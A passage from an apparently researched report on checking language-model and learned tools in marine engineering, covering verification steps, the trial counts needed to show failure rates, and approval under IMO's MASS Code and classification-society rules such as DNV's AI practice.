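4. **Saved model against specification.** The engineer compares the lengths, masses, stiffnesses, connections and loads in the saved file with the original specification. This catches plausible wrong inputs such as the halved stiffness. Software can do it in minutes if the specification is in a form it can read, and by hand it may take an hour or more. The specification has to come from the engineer or client. If the language model wrote it, a misread request will appear in both documents.
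5. **Independent calculation or second solver.** Someone calculates the main result by another method. This catches wrong physics, results from the wrong place or time, and some faults in the solver. The catenary check takes about 15 minutes, while a second model of a complicated system may take days.
6. **Recorded sign-off.** The engineer records the versions of the tool and the rules, the inputs, the checks and any differences that remain, then signs. This catches skipped steps, and helps others find affected designs if someone later discovers a fault in the tool. It takes up to an hour, and more if the earlier steps left no notes.

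For the fifth step, the engineer should decide beforehand how close the two results have to be, because someone who sets the limit only after seeing them will be tempted to explain away a difference. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a language-model system whose results must be within 1% of a textbook solution where there is one. For more complicated structures, the system's developers build a separate model in another program, ANSYS, and allow a difference of 2–3% because the two programs divide the structure differently.

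Before solving, the same system draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm the dimensions, supports and loads. The drawing makes it easy to catch a missing support or a load on the wrong beam. It is much less useful for catching a wrong stiffness, since a soft beam and a stiff one look the same in a drawing.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Checking a tool's output can take longer than the work the tool replaces. Suppose an engineer needs six hours to write a simulation program and a language model needs ten minutes. If the full set of checks takes eight hours, the engineer would have finished sooner by writing the program.

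A program used for a safety-critical decision needs an independent check whether an engineer or a tool wrote it, so it is unfair to count the checking time only for the generated program. If an engineer takes six hours to write the program and the check takes eight hours in both cases, the totals are 14 hours by hand and a little over eight with the tool. But an engineer who has spent six hours writing a program understands it and will have found some of its mistakes along the way, so a generated program may need a longer check.

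A better reply is that the depth of checking can follow the consequence of an error. If $p$ is the chance of a serious error, $q$ the chance that a check catches it, $C$ the cost of the error and $k$ the cost of the check, the check pays for itself when

$$p\,q\,C>k.$$

If there is a 5% chance of error, and a $3,000 check catches 90% of errors, then checking a final mooring design whose failure would cost $5 million prevents an average loss of $225,000. For an early sketch, where an error would waste $2,000 of design work, the check prevents an average loss of only $90 and isn't worth doing. Where lives are at risk, a company should set a minimum level of checking instead of relying on this calculation alone.

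Brief checks can save a lot of time when most of the work is exploratory. If a team compares 50 mooring layouts, spending 20 minutes checking each one and another eight hours on each of the best two would take about 33 hours. Full checks of all 50 would take 400 hours.

This approach depends on judging the consequences correctly, and they can change. A rough analysis from an early sketch may end up in the final design because someone reuses the file. A label on the file listing the checks it has passed would reduce that risk. A team can also give the full check to a random sample of its low-consequence outputs. If the team finds no errors in 60 such checks, the true error rate is probably below about 5%, so the team can use a measured value of $p$ instead of a guess.

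### Measuring what engineers catch

Measuring what a human check catches and misses requires a trial with practising engineers, and there is little evidence so far. *DUCTILE* (2026) describes only two engineers working with a language-model agent that carries out engineering analyses. It proposes a larger study to compare the same engineers' accuracy, time and confidence with and without the agent.

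Such a study should include both obvious and plausible planted errors. Each engineer would work without the tool, with the tool and their usual review, or with the tool and the full sequence of checks. Researchers would record the share of each kind of error that the engineers caught, the time they took and how often they rejected correct work.

The errors should also be rare. In the trials with doctors, half the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, which might make people suspicious. At a more realistic rate of one error in 20, an engineer who reviews 20 analyses sees only one error. Measuring the share of errors caught to within roughly 10 percentage points would then require about 100 engineers for each way of working. That is expensive, but companies could collect similar data more cheaply by planting known errors in routine reviews and removing them before anyone uses the results.

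The radiologists' results suggest that engineers might catch obvious errors but miss plausible ones. If so, a signature based on reading alone would be weak evidence that an analysis is right, and companies would do better to have reviewers examine saved models and do independent calculations than spend longer reading the output. If engineers' usual review caught most plausible errors, the full sequence would be worth doing only for the most serious decisions.

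## Approval of learned tools by classification societies and regulators

A classification society or flag state that approves a tool accepts outputs the tool has not yet produced, whereas an engineer who checks a mooring analysis judges only that analysis. The approving body therefore needs evidence of how often the tool will fail in service and what will happen when it does. Maritime bodies don't seem to have published a failure rate that learned tools must meet, and much of the guidance on such tools is voluntary.

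### Law, class rules and guidance

The main documents differ in who has to follow them:

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| International conventions, such as SOLAS (safety of life at sea) and the COLREGs | Ships registered in the states that have joined them |
| EU Marine Equipment Directive | Makers of certain equipment for ships under EU flags |
| A classification society's rules | Ships that want its certificate; SOLAS requires ships to meet such rules, or equivalent national standards, for structure and machinery |
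| IMO's code for autonomous ships | Nobody, unless a flag state chooses to apply it |
| DNV's recommended practice on AI | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

Using a learned tool does not change these duties. If a camera and a neural network replace a ship's lookout, the ship must still obey the collision regulations.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes it as in force but not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will test the code during an experience-building phase. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

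Those dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead of 2032 for entry into force. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. It had no time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work, so the committee will take that up in December 2026.

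The MASS Code also leaves out many engineering tools. It covers functions on ships and in the remote centres that control them, so it does not apply to a fatigue surrogate in a design office. It excludes warships, and governments are only invited to apply it, as far as practicable, to vessels below 500 gross tonnage, which include many unmanned survey boats.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it affects marine equipment only indirectly. It sets duties for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. As adopted, the Act does not apply these duties directly to products under the Marine Equipment Directive, but it requires the European Commission to take them into account when setting technical specifications and testing standards for those products. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so makers would need to check the amended text to confirm that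 this still holds.

The Directive covers only equipment that international conventions require a flag state to approve, so it also excludes design software. A separate high-risk category in the Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity, and some wind-farm control tools might fall into it.

### DNV's recommended practice

DNV published its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, on 1 September 2023, and that edition was still current in June 2026. In *How to trust systems with AI inside*, Pedersen (2023) wrote for DNV that the practice was intended to demonstrate conformity with the coming AI Act, which he expected to become a de facto global standard. The link between the practice and the Act is weaker for marine equipment than he suggested, because the Act's main duties do not apply directly to such equipment.

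DNV describes the practice as a framework for managing an AI system throughout its life. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* explains that the practice separates the trustworthiness of the system from its responsible management, which concerns ethical principles such as avoiding harm. Trustworthiness can involve trade-offs between properties. For example, making a mooring-failure detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real failures.

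In a presentation for DNV, Hafver (2025) pairs each of five difficulties of AI assurance with a response. The last column illustrates each response using a mooring-failure detector.

| Difficulty | DNV's response | For a mooring-failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Examine the whole system | Test the motion sensors, network, alarm and operator together |
| Change over time | Update the assurance often | Repeat the tests after new lines replace old ones |
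| Wide range of concerns | Involve several disciplines | Ask mooring engineers, statisticians and operators what could go wrong |
| Gaps in knowledge | Base decisions on risk and uncertainty | State how few real line failures the evidence includes |
| Responsibility shared between companies | Divide the system into modules | Have the sensor maker and the model developer each support their own claims |

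This is a sensible way to organise an argument, but a framework of this kind does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two assessors could both follow it and ask for very different numbers of tests.

### From a declared use to a certificate

The MASS Code contains a more concrete procedure. It never mentions AI or machine learning, although IMO's announcement says it will support "AI-enabled" ships. Learned and hand-written software therefore face the same requirements. For a small container ship on which a camera and a learned detector do the lookout's work, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

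1. The company seeking approval describes the intended use. It declares an operating envelope for the whole ship and a narrower "operational design domain" for each system. For the detector, this might be daylight, visibility above 2 nautical miles, waves below 3 metres and no more than ten ships within 6 nautical miles.
2. The company looks for hazards, including events that affect several systems at once. Fog, for instance, would reduce both the detector's range and a remote operator's view through the same camera. The greater the risk, the more independent layers of protection the ship needs.
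3. The company and the flag state agree on what the tests have to show. In DNV's terms these are claims, such as "the detector finds 99% of vessels longer than 5 metres by the time they are 1 nautical mile away". The test plan has to consider unexpected inputs and the system's response to faults.
4. The company collects evidence from simulations, tests of single components and tests of the complete system. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate, which lets the ship operate for a limited time in a limited area during full-scale testing.
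5. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, surveys the ship and issues a safety certificate. An attached record lists the ship's limits and what it must do outside them.
6. The ship's systems log their performance and failures in service, and surveyors inspect operating records at later surveys. If a critical system leaves its design domain, or is about to, the crew or remote operators should get an alert.

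Some of these requirements are hard for a learned detector to meet. For example, IMO wants each autonomous system to detect whether it is inside its design domain. Although instruments can measure wind and visibility, none measures whether an approaching craft resembles those in the detector's training images.

The MASS Code also calls for software to be transparent and explainable in all its decisions, but nobody can fully explain why a neural network mistook a particular buoy for a swimmer, for example. However, the same provision refers to auditable data sources, methods and design documents, so a flag state might accept a thorough record of how the developers trained and tested the network.

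The minimum period for keeping logs is 30 days. That is long enough to investigate a collision, but too short to show detection slowly declining over a year as salt clouds the camera housing. A company that wants to monitor a learned tool properly should keep records for much longer.

### Approval after retraining

A DNV certificate for conventional equipment normally lasts three to five years. When DNV launched its recommended practices, it argued that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI-enabled system. This is true of a model that keeps learning in service, but it exaggerates the problem for most tools. A model frozen before release changes only when someone installs a new version. Its operating conditions can still change, which is why DNV also wants real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and new risk reviews.

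The MASS Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's "compatibility, security and stability". This description fits retraining badly, because a retrained detector may be just as compatible, secure and stable as the old version yet miss small boats that the old version found. The flag state can still demand a survey, and the code separately calls for a review of the intended use after software changes, but a mandatory version of the code should name retraining explicitly.

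Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. If a detector needed 2,995 trials for each version and its developers retrained it monthly, they would have to run nearly 36,000 trials a year. They could instead replay recorded sensor data through the new version and investigate every case where it does worse than the old one. Replays cost little, but developers who reuse the same recordings may tune the model to them, so the assessor should withhold some recordings from them.

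### Other classification societies

Other societies are at an earlier stage or work case by case. Korean Register and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency signed a memorandum in January 2026 to develop a joint framework for testing AI perception on unmanned vessels, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026). The agency plans to contribute systems engineering, and the society its certification experience. The memorandum is only an agreement to do this work, so nobody can use it yet to judge whether a detector is good enough.

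The British society Lloyd's Register says in *LR and KRISO join forces on verification and validation in marine autonomy* that it relies on risk-based verification of individual cases. It hopes that its project with KRISO, a Korean research institute, will lead to a standard procedure. Case-by-case assessment suits unusual ships but makes it hard for developers to know in advance how much evidence to collect.

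ClassNK has guidelines for assessing new technology that existing rules do not cover. India Shipping News describes their use for an autonomous navigation system from the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. The system observes the surroundings, plans how to avoid collisions and steers through the autopilot. This is closer to a working approval route than Korean Register's memorandum, though one system's qualification is weak evidence of whether others would qualify.

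### How many trials it takes

Suppose a tool fails in a share $p$ of cases and testers run $n$ independent trials. The chance that every trial succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough trials that a tool with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

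The table gives the number of trials and the number needed if the plan allows one failure. The last column assumes staged encounters at sea that take 20 minutes each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed | Time for the failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 10,000 hours |

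Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Testers have to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. If they extend a failed test until the results look acceptable, the true confidence will be below 95%.

A good tool can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a tool with a failure rate far below the limit.

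The same arithmetic applies to the verifier in the OceanCoder audit, which rejected all 52 wrong simulation programs. The highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/52}\approx5.6\%.$$

Even this limit is generous, because it rises to 12.7% when only the 22 programs that ran are counted. A perfect score in an audit this small is therefore compatible with missing about one wrong program in eight.

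### Trials that represent service

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the tool will meet in service. Suppose 10% of a ship's encounters are in rough water, and its detector fails in 20% of those but never in calm water. The overall failure rate is 2%. If testers run all 299 trials in calm water, they will see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. With a random mix of conditions, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.2%.

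Trials can also be less independent than they look. If testers stage 30 encounters on each of ten days, but success depends mostly on that day's light and sea state, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten would, and ten successes can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

A random sample may contain too few of the rare conditions that matter most. If severe storms account for one encounter in 1,000, a test of 2,995 encounters will include about three. Assessors should therefore ask for separate results in each important condition. FLOATBench did something similar when it held back all data at certain wind speeds for testing. Day or night, clear weather or fog, and calm or rough water make eight combinations, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each would take 2,392 trials in total.

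### A target from structural engineering

DNV's 2014 standard for offshore wind structures, DNV-OS-J101, set a target nominal failure probability of 1 in 10,000 a year for an ordinary support structure. Engineers calculate this probability from the variability of loads and materials, which they understand from physics, laboratory tests and long experience, rather than demonstrating it by watching 30,000 towers for a year. Learned tools have no comparable body of knowledge behind them, although it would be unfair to require proof by trials alone when steel structures were never held to that requirement.

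The target also applies to a year of operation, whereas a trial usually covers one use. Suppose a ship has 1,000 encounters a year that could end in a collision, and its owner wants the same annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The collision-avoidance system could then fail in at most one encounter in 10 million. Showing this by trials would take about 30 million encounters without a failure, which is impossible at sea.

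For a design tool, the comparison is less severe. If a surrogate gives a dangerously low load for one tower in 1,000, later checks catch 90% of those errors, and a tower with an uncaught error has a 1% chance of failing each year, the surrogate adds

$$0.001\times0.1\times0.01=0.000001$$

to the average tower's annual probability of failure. That is one hundredth of the target. The result depends on the later checks being independent of the surrogate, and it is an average that would not reassure the owner of the badly designed tower.

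### Evidence and protection beyond trials

Simulation can supply far more encounters than sea trials, but simulated images may lack the spray, glare and odd-looking craft that cause failures at sea. Testers can check for this by using real vessels to repeat a few hundred of the simulated encounters and comparing the results. If the detector misses boats at sea that it found in the simulator, a large count of simulated successes is poor evidence of its reliability. IMO recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test but does not accept simulation as a replacement for one.

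A second option is to run the tool beside the existing method while the crew or an established program keeps making the decisions. A ship with 20 encounters a day would collect 2,995 in about 150 days, in real weather and without any risk from the tool's mistakes. Someone then has to work out which was right in each disagreement, and if the crew and the tool both miss the same kayak, there will be no disagreement to investigate. The trial also can't show what would have happened after a manoeuvre the ship never made. These limits matter less for surrogates and rule assistants, since an engineer can compare every answer with the full simulator or the official text.

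A conventional fallback limits the harm from a failure. Under the MASS Code, a ship that leaves its operating envelope should enter a prearranged safe state, such as slowing down, holding position or anchoring. For a surrogate, the fallback is the full simulator. In both cases something has to trigger the switch. A lost camera signal can easily do so, but a detector that mistakes a kayak for a wave may not, because it gives no sign of a fault.

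Handing control to a person also takes time. The MASS Code calls for operators to have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over, and they would not have that time after a late detection.

Ordinary software can enforce limits that the learned part can't override. A few lines of code can reject a wind speed above a surrogate's training range, cap a ship's speed in fog or block a course across a charted shoal. Engineers can read and test such code much more thoroughly than a neural network. But it protects only against hazards that somebody thought to list, and it needs correct inputs. On the Royal Majesty, a program that blocked courses across shoals would have used the same wrong position as the autopilot.

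Together, such layers can reduce the number of trials a great deal. In the example with 1,000 encounters a year, suppose a separate radar alarm catches 99% of the detector's misses and a remote operator catches 99% of the rest. The detector could then fail in one encounter in 1,000 and the ship would still meet the target:

$$0.001\times0.01\times0.01=0.0000001.$$

Testing the detector would take 2,995 trials instead of 30 million. The radar alarm and the operator would each need 299 trials, in which testers cause the failures that these layers should catch. Each of the three results would hold at 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%.

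The example uses an optimistic assumption about the operator. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people who supervise a reliable system miss many of its errors. If the operator catches only half of the remaining misses, the detector needs a failure rate of one in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 trials to demonstrate. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. A small plastic boat in rough seas may be hard for the camera, the radar and the operator to detect, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly understate the risk.

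Writing for ABS in *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) says the industry's attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Supervision makes autonomy safer only if the supervisor has independent information and enough time to use it.

### Do probabilistic tools fit class rules?

Chad Fuhrmann argues in The Maritime Executive that probabilistic AI does not fit rules written for predictable equipment, and that approval now has to cover how a system interprets poor sensor data and who is accountable for its decisions.

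The societies' replies differ in emphasis. Patrick Ryan of ABS points out that it has already classed an unmanned ocean-going platform made by Saildrone, and his colleague Paul Karam describes change in the industry as "a continuous evolution, not a discontinuous one". Korean Register sees a bigger change, because existing frameworks assume that a human crew makes the main decisions on board. DNV responds by treating uncertainty as part of the assessment.

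One objection to approving learned tools is that a test in one condition may not show how they will perform in others. If a crane lifts 125% of its rated load, a surveyor can reasonably expect it to lift 100%, because a smaller load puts less stress on the same parts. But a detector that finds a boat in thick fog may still miss one in thin fog with the sun behind the boat, so surveyors can't test only the worst condition and assume that the easier ones are safe. This is a stronger objection than the fact that learned tools sometimes fail, since structural rules already accept a small probability of failure and the strength of steel varies from plate to plate.

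The replies do not fully answer this version. Testing control software in simulation, as ABS does, covers more cases but not all. Protective layers help more, because they limit the damage from unpredicted failures. A learned tool fits class rules reasonably well when conventional equipment or software can contain its errors, but poorly when nothing else would stop an unusual input from causing an accident.

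### Comparing approvals with service records

The best test of these schemes is whether approved tools are as reliable in service as their approval evidence suggested. To allow this comparison, the society would publish each tool's declared envelope, the number of trials and failures in each condition, and the failure rate that the trials ruled out. Operators would then report failures in service using the same definitions.

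The experience-building phase for the MASS Code is a good opportunity to collect this information. IMO has asked its working group to design a reporting template and specify a data repository at the December session. The template should record software versions, weather, human overrides, and entries into a safe state. It also has to include uneventful encounters, since ten failures in 1,000 encounters is a much higher failure rate than ten in a million. Twenty ships with 1,000 encounters each would supply 20,000 in a year, which is enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 6,700 if no failures occurred.

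At 95% confidence, a tool worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a fair test. If many approved tools exceeded their limits in service, the tests were probably unrepresentative, or developers had submitted very many poor tools. Flag states would have good reason to accept the same kind of evidence for more demanding roles if the limits held even after retraining and in new waters.

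A second experiment could begin sooner. Several societies would independently assess the same tool from the same evidence, without knowing that the organisers had planted a serious weakness, such as a failure to detect objects in low sun. The organisers would record who found the weakness and the further tests and limits each society required. If the decisions varied widely, approval would depend heavily on which society a developer chose, and agreeing on minimum test numbers would be more urgent than writing further principles.
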